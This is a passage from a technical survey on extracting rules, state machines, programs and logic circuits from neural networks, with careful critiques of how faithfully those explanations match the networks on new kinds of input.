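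A ReLU unit follows one simple formula while it is on and outputs 0 while it is off. The method uses this to list, for each unit in the first layer, the combinations of categories that switch the unit on and the formula it then follows. It combines these lists to do the same for the next layer, and so on up to the output.

Lal and Mithal's small example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. It has two hidden units. After simplification, each outputs 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and 0 for any other tomato. The output unit adds these values and subtracts 1, so the complete rule is that the result is positive only for red tomatoes that aren't small. The rule also assumes that each tomato has exactly one colour and one size, but this constraint is harmless because the data are encoded that way.

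The real networks had two hidden layers, of 6 and 3 units, and 6 to 9 input features. Even so, the list for the census data had 12,802 rules, and those for the other three datasets had 2,064, 280 and 182. Lal and Mithal do not report running times.

They also tried keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training record, which cut the census list to 553 rules with a fidelity of 0.992 on test data. They conclude that it is safe to shorten the lists, but some of their own results are evidence against this. On data about nursery school admissions, the shortened list had a fidelity of 0.985 overall but only 0.531 on the cases that the network got wrong. On data about cars, the fidelity on the network's mistakes was 0.538. The shortened lists therefore fail to reproduce almost half of the network's mistakes on these two datasets, which matters to anyone trying to understand those mistakes.

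### How hard it is to check a rule

A rule extracted by a rougher method can still be checked afterwards. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, shows that deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample is enough to show quickly that a rule is false, but every known method for confirming a true rule takes time exponential in the size of the problem in the worst case.

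The proof uses logic puzzles that ask for a choice of true or false for each of many variables so that every statement in a list holds. Wurm shows how to turn any such puzzle into a network whose output can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking rules would therefore give a fast method for solving all these puzzles, and nobody has found one. This is a worst-case result, so solvers may still be quick on many small networks.

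Wurm also considers whole sets of rules. It is at least as hard to decide whether ordinary if-then rules contradict each other, or whether they fail to determine the output for some inputs.

Wurm also proves a limit that holds even with unlimited computing time. If a network takes real numbers as inputs, no finite set of ordinary if-then rules can determine its exact numerical output everywhere, unless that output is constant. A non-constant output must rise or fall somewhere, and within a small enough region there, every rule's if-part is either true throughout or false throughout. Rearranging the outputs inside that region gives a different network that obeys the same rules. Lal and Mithal's exact lists don't contradict this theorem, because their networks have a finite number of possible inputs and the lists only have to give the right class.

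### Small changes around one image

Current methods for image networks make the problem easier by proving a weaker guarantee. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) searches for a set of pixels that, if kept at their exact values, guarantee the same class when all the other pixels change slightly. For handwritten digits, each of the other pixels can change by at most 5% of the range from black to white. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as painting over the other pixels or showing the network a different image.

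Testing pixels one at a time is slow, but it isn't safe to free several together just because each passed a separate test. In the network with $2a + b + c$, changing $a$ alone or $b$ alone from (1,1,1) still gives a yes, but changing both gives (0,0,1) and a no.

FAME gets around this by calculating how much each pixel could contribute to a wrong answer. For each wrong class $i$, it computes an upper limit $\bar b_i$ on how far that class is ahead of the correct one, which is negative when the correct class is safely ahead. It also computes the most, $c_{ij}$, that changing pixel $j$ could add. A set $A$ of pixels can vary together if

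$$\bar b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every wrong class } i.$$

For example, if the correct class leads by at least 10 and three pixels can reduce this lead by at most 2, 3 and 7, FAME can free the first two together but not all three. These limits may be too high but are never too low, so FAME never frees a pixel wrongly but may keep pixels it could have freed. To tighten the limits, it repeats the calculation while restricting how many more pixels may vary at once.

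Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, the leading earlier method, on four small networks for digits and traffic signs. On a traffic-sign network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 20 units, VERIX+ kept 338 features and took 185 seconds on average, while FAME kept 322 and took 7 seconds. On the other traffic-sign network, FAME gave longer explanations than VERIX+, with 333 features compared with 313. Running VERIX+ on FAME's result ensures that no superfluous pixels remain, and on the convolutional network the two steps took 138 seconds in total.

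They also tested a deeper network, with five convolutional layers and two further layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and ships. VERIX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, for changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. They report a lower average of 241 for the full procedure, although its extra steps should only free more pixels. The two averages may cover different images. With either figure, the explanations still contained roughly half to three quarters of the image on average.

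Boumazouza and colleagues mention two other approaches from 2025, both by Bassan and colleagues. One proves explanations using a simplified version of the network, and the other trains networks to produce short sufficient reasons themselves. These methods are still very far from handling the large language models now in common use.

### Image classifiers that need few pixels

One can also test whether some pixels are enough, rather than prove it, by hiding the rest and seeing what the network does. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) did this with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They replaced pixels with the average value over all images, choosing the ones that lowered the network's confidence least, until only a small set remained that kept the confidence above a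 threshold.

On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of the pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. On ImageNet, about 9% were enough for 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they showed mainly the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues then asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images with only 5% of the pixels visible. They were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the whole image. The networks did almost as well on these pixels as on full images. The table gives accuracies in %.

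| Network | Full images | Same network, its chosen 5% | New network trained on the chosen 5% | New network trained on a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The new networks are the main evidence that the pixels carry real information about the class and that the original networks weren't just overconfident about unusual images. On ImageNet, a new network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the original network on full images. The pixels are also informative in new images from the same benchmark, but this may only reflect a pattern specific to that dataset.

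This evidence is weakened because the chosen pixels' positions could give away the class. The original network chose the pixels that best supported its own prediction, for test images as well as training images, and its predictions were usually correct, so a new network might learn to use the positions. Random pixels don't have this problem and still allowed about 50% accuracy, so a few scattered pixels clearly carry signal, but it is less certain that 5% of the pixels contain nearly all of it.

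These results don't prove that a rule is sufficient, because hiding pixels tests a single replacement value, while a sufficient rule has to hold for every value the other inputs could take. Suppose that in the network with $2a + b + c$, each input is 1 in 40% of the records. Carter and colleagues' method would test "b = 1" by setting $a$ and $c$ to their average, 0.4. The sum is then $0.8 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.2$ and the network outputs yes, so "b = 1" passes. But it isn't a sufficient rule, because the network outputs no for (0,1,0).

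A mostly blank image is also out-of-distribution, meaning that such images were rare or absent in the training data, so the network's confidence on the bamboo alone doesn't prove that it didn't use the panda in the full photograph. The chosen pixels are also specific to one network. A ResNet18 was only 26% accurate when Carter and colleagues showed it the pixels chosen using another ResNet18 trained on the same full images.

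The results are still a good reason to distrust explanations that look sensible. Carter and colleagues point out that if a network relies on such pixels, a faithful explanation has to look like nonsense. They reduced this reliance somewhat by erasing a random 20% of the pixels in training and testing. ResNet18 then needed more pixels to make a confident prediction. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 80% on blurred or otherwise damaged images and fell by one percentage point on normal ones.

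On CIFAR-10, 5% of the pixels were enough to determine the class when the rest took one fixed value. FAME later had to keep at least half of the pixels on average to guarantee the class against changes to the rest too small for a person to notice. The networks and confidence requirements differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a proof requires keeping many more pixels.

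## State machines and simplified models of networks that match brackets

The proofs described above apply to networks with a fixed number of inputs, such as 784 pixels. A network that reads text has to handle strings of any length, so a rule for it needs a different form. Researchers often study such networks on strings of brackets, because the correct rule is short and they know it exactly.

### Why balanced brackets need unbounded counting

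A string is balanced if every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later on, as in "(()())". To check this, one can read from left to right and count the brackets that are still open. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols. A string of length $n$ is balanced if

$$o(n) = c(n) \quad\text{and}\quad o(j) \ge c(j) \ \text{ for every } j.$$

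The second condition excludes strings such as ")(". The difference $o(j) - c(j)$ is the nesting depth.

A finite state machine reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each symbol either changes its state or leaves it the same, and the machine accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. To recognise balanced strings up to two levels deep, a machine needs four states: "nothing open", "one open", "two open" and "failed". Only "nothing open" is accepting.

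No finite-state machine can match brackets at every depth. Suppose a machine has 100 states. There are 101 strings made of 0 to 100 opening brackets, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state, for example those with 40 and 60 brackets. If 40 closing brackets follow, the machine must give the same answer for both, although only the first is balanced. The general form of this argument is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains.

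However, every dataset has a maximum nesting depth. If that depth is 11, a machine with 13 states gets every example right, and so does a counter with no limit. The data can't show which of these rules a network has learned, or whether it has learned some stranger rule that also fits.

### Extracting a machine by asking questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, looked for finite state machines that behave like trained recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one symbol $x_t$ at a time and updates a list of numbers $h_t$, its hidden state:

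$$h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

After the last symbol, the network accepts or rejects the string based on its hidden state. This resembles a state machine, but the network has a practically unlimited number of possible hidden states.

Their method uses L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* builds a machine from the answers to membership questions ("does this string belong?") and equivalence questions ("is this machine correct?"). If the machine is wrong, the answer to an equivalence question must include a counterexample, a string that the machine gets wrong. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) explains that L\* keeps a table of beginnings and endings of strings and records whether each combination belongs. Beginnings with identical rows count as the same state.

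For brackets, L\* starts with a table whose only ending is the empty string. Neither "(" nor ")" is balanced by itself, so they have the same entry, and the first proposed machine puts them in the same state. The machine must accept "()", so it also accepts "))". The network rejects "))", so this string is a counterexample, and L\* adds the ending ")" to the table.

| Beginning | Balanced with nothing added? | Balanced with ")" added? | State |
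|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | nothing open |
| "()" | yes | no | nothing open |
| "(" | no | yes | one open |
| ")" | no | no | failed |
| "((" | no | no | failed |

The new machine is correct for strings one level deep, but it treats "((" as a failure. The counterexample "(())" leads to a machine that is correct for two levels. When Weiss and colleagues applied their method to a bracket network, the first two counterexamples it found were "))" and "(())".

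Membership questions are easy to answer by running the string through the network. Equivalence questions are hard because there are infinitely many strings to check, so Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately:

1. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as a state of a second machine. At the start, there is only one region.
2. They trace the second machine and the machine proposed by L\* in parallel, starting with the shortest strings.
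3. If the network and the proposed machine disagree about a string, that string is a counterexample, and L\* proposes a new machine.
4. Sometimes two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed machine. The method then finds an ending that makes the proposed machine accept one string and reject the other, and runs both extended strings through the network. If the network disagrees with the proposed machine on either, the method has a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too large, and the method splits it.
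5. The search ends when the two machines agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is genuine because the network has classified it. But the method doesn't prove that the extracted machine matches the network, because the two machines can agree with each other and still differ from it. Weiss and colleagues tested the method on 54 networks they had trained on random machines with 5 or 10 states. It recovered the original machine in 36 cases, but in one case it stopped at a machine with only two states, which matched the network poorly.

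### Networks with perfect scores

Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks on about 44,700 strings each, made up of letters and brackets nested up to 11 levels deep. Both networks classified all their training strings correctly. Within 400 seconds, the method extracted machines that followed the bracket rule up to depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the machines reached only depths 2 and 3 and agreed with the networks 87% and 94% of the time.

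The networks were right about all the training strings, including those 11 levels deep, so these machines don't show that the networks can't count beyond 8. L\* learned just one more level from nearly every counterexample, and it ran out of time at 8. The 0.02% disagreement is about nine strings per network, presumably the deepest ones.

One of the last counterexamples, however, was an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, so that network had not learned the bracket rule despite its perfect score.

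Two other networks had perfect scores on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. One had to recognise lists such as "[S,N,T]", but it also accepted "[S,", which has no closing bracket. The other had to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between, but it accepted "aca11". Correct machines for these tasks need only six and seven states. The extracted machines had 441 and 118 states, and they agreed with the networks on all the training strings and on at least 99.9% of random strings of various lengths. A machine with 441 states is hard to read, but its size shows that the network's behaviour is complicated, because L\* always proposes the smallest machine that fits the answers it has received.

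The best-known example is a network that learned to recognise simple e-mail addresses. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the search found in a few seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It also accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds.

In this case, the search for counterexamples exposed the errors, but the method never found a faithful machine. The last complete machine it proposed had 134 states and agreed with the network on the training strings about as often as expected by chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine can describe this network.

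The way they made the data may explain the errors. They generated valid addresses at least nine symbols long and made the invalid ones by changing up to nine symbols of a valid one. Invalid strings as short as "25.net" were therefore probably rare, so training did little to teach the network to reject them. As with Bench-Capon's welfare network, the test data came from the same process as the training data, so testing couldn't reveal the problem.

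### Simplified models of transformers

Modern language models are transformers, which process all the symbols of a string in parallel. In an attention layer, each position $i$ computes a list of numbers called a query, $q_i$, and a list called a key, $k_i$. Position $i$ then takes in information from each position $j$ up to and including itself, with the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}.$$

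Position $i$ therefore takes in most from the positions whose keys best match its query.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict which type of bracket has to close next in balanced strings with 20 types of brackets and up to 10 levels of nesting. A state machine would be useless as an explanation here, because it would need a separate state for each possible sequence of open brackets. Ten open brackets of 20 types can form $20^{10}$ sequences, or about 10 trillion. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) makes the general point that the number of states grows exponentially with depth.

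A transformer can solve the task by using its first layer to compute the depth at each position and its second layer to find the latest opening bracket at the current depth. After "([]", for example, the depth is 1 and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")". The trained transformers appeared to do roughly this.

To understand the second layer, Friedman and colleagues simplified it in three ways:

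- **Fewer dimensions.** They collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and found the directions in which these varied most. They kept only the first few of these directions and discarded the rest of the 32 dimensions.
- **Clusters.** They grouped the same keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the weight to the position with the highest score. Unlike the other two methods, this doesn't use any data.

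Researchers commonly use such simplifications to make a network easier to interpret. Friedman and colleagues also ran each simplified model as a network and measured how often its predictions matched the original's in several tests of 20,000 strings each. Some strings had the same patterns of opening and closing as training strings, but with different bracket types. Other tests used new patterns, and one used strings with deeper nesting than in training.

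On familiar strings, a simplified model with only four dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. On deeper strings, the original was about 75% accurate, and a simplified model with eight dimensions failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. A model simplified with one-hot attention matched the original well on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. This method therefore overstated how well the network performed, while the other two methods understated it.

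The errors suggest that the gap arose because the simplified models kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, but lost some finer differences. When they were wrong, they often picked a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. On familiar strings, the coarse information was usually enough.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained these on about 200,000 Java functions with at most three levels of nested brackets, then simplified them by reducing the dimensions of one attention head at a time (a head is one of several attention mechanisms that work in parallel in a layer). The simplified models matched the originals more closely on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for repeated words, such as variable names. Simplifying one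 head reduced agreement on these to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly.

However, there was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In a separate task, translating instructions into commands, there was no gap on one test of new combinations and only a small one on a test with longer sequences.

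### A regularity in the network or in the explanation

Weiss and colleagues found networks that relied on regularities in their datasets. The list network's rule worked on strings like those in its dataset but failed on "[S,". The machine with 441 states was useful because it matched the network's behavior rather than the correct rule.

In the bracket experiments by Friedman and colleagues, the network handled new patterns almost perfectly, but the explanation was specific to the dataset. The simplified four-dimensional model matched the network almost perfectly on familiar strings, so a reader would have had good reason to trust it and would have wrongly predicted that the network would fail on new patterns.

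Comparing the network, the explanation and the correct answer on new kinds of input can show which problem one has. If the network and the explanation make the same mistake, the problem is in the network, whereas an explanation that differs from a correct network is itself wrong. Finding unfaithful explanations doesn't require the correct answers, but it does require inputs that differ from the training data in a relevant way. An explanation that scores well on one such test may still fail another. One-hot attention, for example, passed the test with new patterns but failed the one with deeper strings.

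Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that using more varied data to build the simplified model might help. But they point out that a feature can matter a lot for new inputs and still account for little of the variation in the keys and queries. A method that keeps only the largest variations would still discard it.

Extracted state machines can have the same weakness. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied Weiss and colleagues' method to small transformers, using the numbers just before the output as the hidden state. The method recovered the correct machine every time for brackets up to one or two levels deep. It also did so for two of three transformers trained to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. But these transformers worked only on strings shorter than the 32 symbols they had seen in training.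 Near the end of strings of 100 symbols, the extracted machines agreed with them only about half the time, no better than guessing. The search had checked short strings, where the textbook rule and the network agree.

Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on valid strings. For brackets one level deep, these transformers got almost nothing right near the end of long test strings, because they had never learned that an early mistake makes a string permanently invalid. The extracted machines matched the transformers almost perfectly there and had no "failed" state, which revealed this gap.

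Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, build a model that imitates the transformer one symbol at a time, then extract a state machine from it. Adriaensen and Maene object that the machine's states then correspond to those of the imitation, not to anything in the transformer.

### Several rules that fit the same data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed a dataset to fit two rules. Every string was either balanced or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could learn the full rule for balance or only check that the numbers are equal. The researchers trained 270 transformers, all of which reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, and then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but aren't balanced.

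Some networks rejected these strings, as the full rule requires, and others accepted them. A small third group accepted any of the new strings that started with an opening bracket. These networks can't have used the opening-bracket rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified about half of the unbalanced ones. So a description based on familiar strings could be accurate but useless for predicting what these networks did with new ones.

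The researchers could often use a network's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. In some networks, a head's attention weights distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions. These networks usually followed the full rule. Li and colleagues then made all the heads spread their attention evenly. This worsened answers on new strings in networks with one type of these heads, as expected, but improved them in networks with another type. Heads of the second type were a sign that a network followed the full rule, even though they interfered with following it.

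On familiar strings, the same intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Interventions usually give stronger evidence than observation about a network's internal computation, but these results suggest that they also need testing on new kinds of input. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows theoretically that transformers can solve bracket tasks with many different attention patterns, including completely even attention, which is a reason for caution when interpreting attention.

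### Programs extracted from transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for extracting short programs that describe a transformer's internal computation as well as its outputs. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The method rewrites the transformer as an equivalent program, removes every part that has little effect on the output, and replaces the remaining operations with simpler ones where possible. For a transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, these steps reduced a program of 16,201,616 lines to three.

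For brackets up to four levels deep, the result was a program of four lines. It computes what share of the symbols so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start of the string. It allows another opening bracket if

$$p_{\text{open}} - p_{\text{close}} < 4\,p_{\text{start}}.$$

Attention computes averages, so it gives shares rather than counts. But the start marker occurs only once, so its share after $n$ symbols is $1/n$. Multiplying both sides of the condition by $n$ shows that it means "fewer than four brackets are open". The program allows a closing bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets, and it allows the string to end if the two shares are equal.

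Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on strings of fewer than 50 symbols but compared them with the programs on strings of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same predictions as the transformer throughout at least 90% of the strings. This is a fairly low bar, since a program that passes could still be wrong about one string in ten. The method succeeded for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which transformers also worked for longer strings, and for none of the three on which they didn't. (A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as balanced brackets.)

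Some of the transformers that failed on longer strings did yield programs when the researchers compared program and transformer only on strings of the training length. But such a program may not match the transformer on longer strings, so it can't explain why the transformer fails there.

*Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts readable programs, but from a transformer specially designed for the purpose, whereas Huang and colleagues use ordinary ones.

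Other recent work looks for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) finds that circuits often reproduce a model's correct answers but not its errors, so they can't explain why it fails. *Certified Circuits* (2026) selects circuits that provably stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset, and reports that these work better on out-of-distribution inputs.

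Researchers have also returned to state machines to describe AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small machines from records of which step directly followed which, and uses them to predict an agent's next step and whether it will fail. Unlike L\*, this method doesn't query the agent, so if a step is missing from the machine, the agent may be unable to take it, or the situation that leads to it may never have come up in the records.

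## Rules for detecting sadness in tweets

Unlike balanced brackets, sadness in tweets has no exact definition, so researchers can't compare a sadness detector's rule with the correct one. They can still check whether an extracted rule matches the network, and whether the rule depends on how the tweets were collected.

Two projects extracted logic from transformers trained on the same tweets. The tweets come from the emotion task in *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), a set of tweet classification tasks. Each tweet is labeled as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. There are 3,257 tweets for training, 374 for tuning and 1,421 for testing.

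### Turning neurons into conditions

*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called NeuroLogic and applies it to DistilBERT, a six-layer transformer with about 66 million parameters. The network labels 80.59% of the test tweets correctly. Each layer produces a list of numbers that summarises the tweet, and the network computes the label from the last layer's list. NeuroLogic treats each number as the output of a neuron and turns it into a true-or-false condition, such as "this neuron is at 0.7 or above".

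To find a good threshold $t$ for sadness, the method tries every value that the neuron takes on the tweets and computes a score called purity:

$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{\text{sad tweets with } z \ge t}{\text{all sad tweets}} + \frac{\text{other tweets with } z < t}{\text{all other tweets}}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's value. A useless condition scores about 1 and a perfect one scores 2. For example, if the neuron reaches 0.7 on 90 of 100 sad tweets and on 30 of 300 other tweets, the purity is 90/100 + 270/300 = 1.8. The method keeps the best threshold for each neuron, then picks the 15 purest neurons for each emotion.

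Each clause combines several of these conditions, and a tweet counts as sad if it satisfies at least one clause. A decision-tree learner then shortens the clauses from 15 conditions to about four or five. In the last layer, the rule for sadness has 38 clauses.

Geng and colleagues extracted a separate set of rules from each layer. Their accuracy rose from 38.92% for the first layer to 80.58% for the last.

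### Tying the conditions to words

A reader can't learn anything about tweets from a condition about a neuron, so Geng and colleagues hid one word at a time and ran the tweet through the network again. If one of the rule's conditions changed, they recorded the word and its position. "Sad at the end" means that "sad" was in the last fifth of its sentence. In other patterns, the word came shortly before or after the subject or the main verb.

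In the second layer, one of the top patterns for sadness is "user at the start". "User" is what remains of "@user", which replaces account names in these tweets. The rules from this layer show which words affect some neurons early in the computation. Their accuracy is only 43.70%, so they can't describe well how the network labels tweets, and the "user" pattern isn't good evidence that the network associates replies with sadness. Geng and colleagues suggest that the early layers process sentence structure, which fits earlier research on transformers.

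From the fourth layer on, the top pattern is "sad at the end". The 15 top patterns in the last layer use only seven words: "sad", "lost", "depression", "depressing", "sadness", "nightmare" and "anxiety". Four of them contain "sad", either at the end, at the start, after the subject or after the verb. Geng and colleagues count 31 occurrences of "sad", with 27 at the end and 26 after a verb, so at least 22 fit both patterns. They conclude that the deeper layers respond mostly to whether a word is present. The rule "if the tweet contains 'sad'" would be simpler and probably just as good.

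Hiding the word "sad" at the end of a tweet switched one neuron in the last layer in 21 of 27 cases. This intervention tests the rule's conditions, not the network's answer. Geng and colleagues don't report how often the network then stopped labelling the tweet as sad.

They did compare the word patterns with EmoLex, a dictionary of words that people associate with particular emotions. The dictionary method labels a tweet as sad if it contains any word on the sadness list. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are sad) with recall (the share of sad tweets that the method flags):

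$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The dictionary scored 0.297 and NeuroLogic's patterns scored 0.499. The dictionary's top ten words include "terrorism" and "feeling", which are poor signs of sadness, while NeuroLogic's include "mourn" and "nightmare". The comparison isn't a very demanding test of NeuroLogic, because its words come from a network trained on TweetEval and the dictionary's don't. The scores also measure how well the patterns find sad tweets, not how well they match the network.

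An F1 score of 0.499 is low. Even if every tweet the patterns flagged were sad, they would miss two thirds of the sad tweets. F1 for one emotion isn't directly comparable with accuracy over all four, but it seems clear that Geng and colleagues have two explanations of very different quality. The rules about neurons are accurate but mean little to a person. People can read the word patterns, but these miss many sad tweets. Someone who sees "80.58%" next to "sad at the end" could easily think the figure applies to the word patterns.

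### Why equal accuracy doesn't imply agreement

The rules from the last layer have almost the same accuracy as the network, 80.58% compared with 80.59%. Each is wrong about roughly 276 of the 1,421 test tweets, but they could be wrong about different ones.

Let $r$ be the accuracy of the rules and $n$ the accuracy of the network. The rules are wrong on a share $1-r$ of the tweets and the network on a share $1-n$, so at least one of them is wrong on at most $(1-r)+(1-n)$ of the tweets. On all the others, both give the correct label and therefore agree:

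$$\text{agreement} \;\ge\; 1 - (1-r) - (1-n) \;=\; r + n - 1$$

Here the lowest possible agreement is 0.8058 + 0.8059 − 1 = 0.6117, or about 61%. This worst case occurs if the two never misclassify the same tweet. They then disagree on the 276 + 276 = 552 tweets that one of them misclassifies, and agree on the remaining 869. The example with Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan was such a worst case.

There is also an upper limit, because the rules and the network disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ:

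$$\text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |n - r|$$

The table applies both limits to the rules from each layer.

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules (%) | Possible agreement with the network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92 | 20 to 58 |
| 2 | 43.70 | 24 to 63 |
| 3 | 62.84 | 43 to 82 |
| 4 | 66.92 | 48 to 86 |
| 5 | 78.89 | 59 to 98 |
| 6 | 80.58 | 61 to almost 100 |

For the first two layers, the upper limit is low enough to reject the rules as a description of the network's answers. For the last layer, the accuracies are compatible with almost any level of fidelity. Geng and colleagues report fidelity for four small datasets but not for the tweets. In their appendix, they give the accuracy of the strongest rule for each emotion and treat it as a sign that the rules match the network internally, but accuracy does not measure fidelity.

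The real agreement is probably well above 61%, because the last layer's rules use some of the neurons that the network uses to compute its answer. But the published figures don't show whether the rules reproduce any of the network's 276 mistakes.

### Replacing a whole network with logic

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, measured agreement directly. They replaced entire transformers with logic circuits, partly to make them readable and partly so they would run fast on small devices. After training on the TweetEval emotions, DistilGPT2, which has six layers, had an accuracy of 74.7%, and the first six layers of BERT had an accuracy of 80.0%.

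In the circuit, every word piece (a word or part of one) has a code that depends on the word, and a state that can change from layer to layer. Each layer works in three steps:

1. For each attention head, the circuit selects the word pieces to which a given piece attends.
2. It checks conditions such as "head 0 has selected a piece in state 12".
3. If-then rules use these conditions to determine the piece's next state.

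After the last layer, each condition that holds adds a whole number of votes for or against each emotion, and the emotion with the most votes becomes the prediction.

The researchers built two versions. Order selection gives the word pieces integer scores in the first step and selects those with scores close to the highest. Rule selection uses if-then rules in the first step as well, so everything before the final vote is a rule.

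The circuits can be much smaller than the networks because they only have to deal with inputs that occur in the training data. Engineers call all other combinations of conditions "don't-care" inputs, since a circuit may give any output for them. In a simple example, a circuit has two conditions, "attends to a word like 'exhausted'" and "attends to a word like 'cry'", which always occur together in the training tweets:

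| Like "exhausted" | Like "cry" | Network's output in training |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | sad |
| no | no | not sad |
| yes | no | never occurs |
| no | yes | never occurs |

The rule "if a tweet contains a word like 'exhausted', it is sad" fits this table perfectly, and so does the same rule with "cry". Each is shorter than a rule that requires both words. But the two rules give opposite answers for a tweet that contains "exhausted" but not "cry", and the conversion does not ensure that the circuit's answer for that tweet matches the network's.

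Such gaps are very common. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have over a million combinations, of which 3,000 tweets could cover at most about 0.3%, and the circuits use far more than 20 conditions. Don't-care inputs resemble the constraints that shortened the proved rules above, but those proofs at least guaranteed the output for every input that met the constraint. Li and colleagues also let their larger rules make some errors on the training tweets to keep the rules short.

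### Fitting only the network's correct answers

Li and colleagues fitted the circuits only to training tweets that the network had classified correctly. For DistilGPT2, this left out 225 of the 3,257 tweets. They argue that a small circuit shouldn't use its limited capacity to copy the network's mistakes.

Leaving out DistilGPT2's mistakes makes sense for a device that has to classify tweets, but it makes the circuit a worse description of the network. Li and colleagues tested the effect once for each version. With order selection, leaving out the mistakes raised the circuit's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.3% and lowered its agreement with the network from 72.0% to 71.0%. The loss is small, but anyone using the circuit to understand the network's mistakes is relying on one built without any examples of them.

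The next table gives the main results as percentages. The circuits' results are averages over five runs. The bag of words, a simple model for comparison, gives each word piece a weight for each emotion and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. Li and colleagues fitted it to the same tweets. The last column shows agreement on 2,000 tweets from other TweetEval tasks, which include detecting irony and offensive language.

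| Network | Model fitted to it | Accuracy | Agreement with the network | Agreement on other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | Order selection | 67.7 | 71.0 | 62.3 |
| | Rule selection | 56.4 | 58.2 | 47.6 |
| | Bag of words | 64.0 | 65.3 | 42.8 |
| BERT, 6 layers | Order selection | 71.1 | 75.2 | 62.7 |
| | Rule selection | 61.8 | 63.3 | 48.4 |
| | Bag of words | 63.8 | 68.7 | 47.3 |

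Order selection clearly does better than the bag of words, especially on the other tweets, so these circuits capture something about the networks beyond a list of emotional words. Rule selection, the version closest to a pure set of rules, matches the networks less well than the bag of words does on the emotion tweets. A table of word weights would predict DistilGPT2's labels better than those rules.

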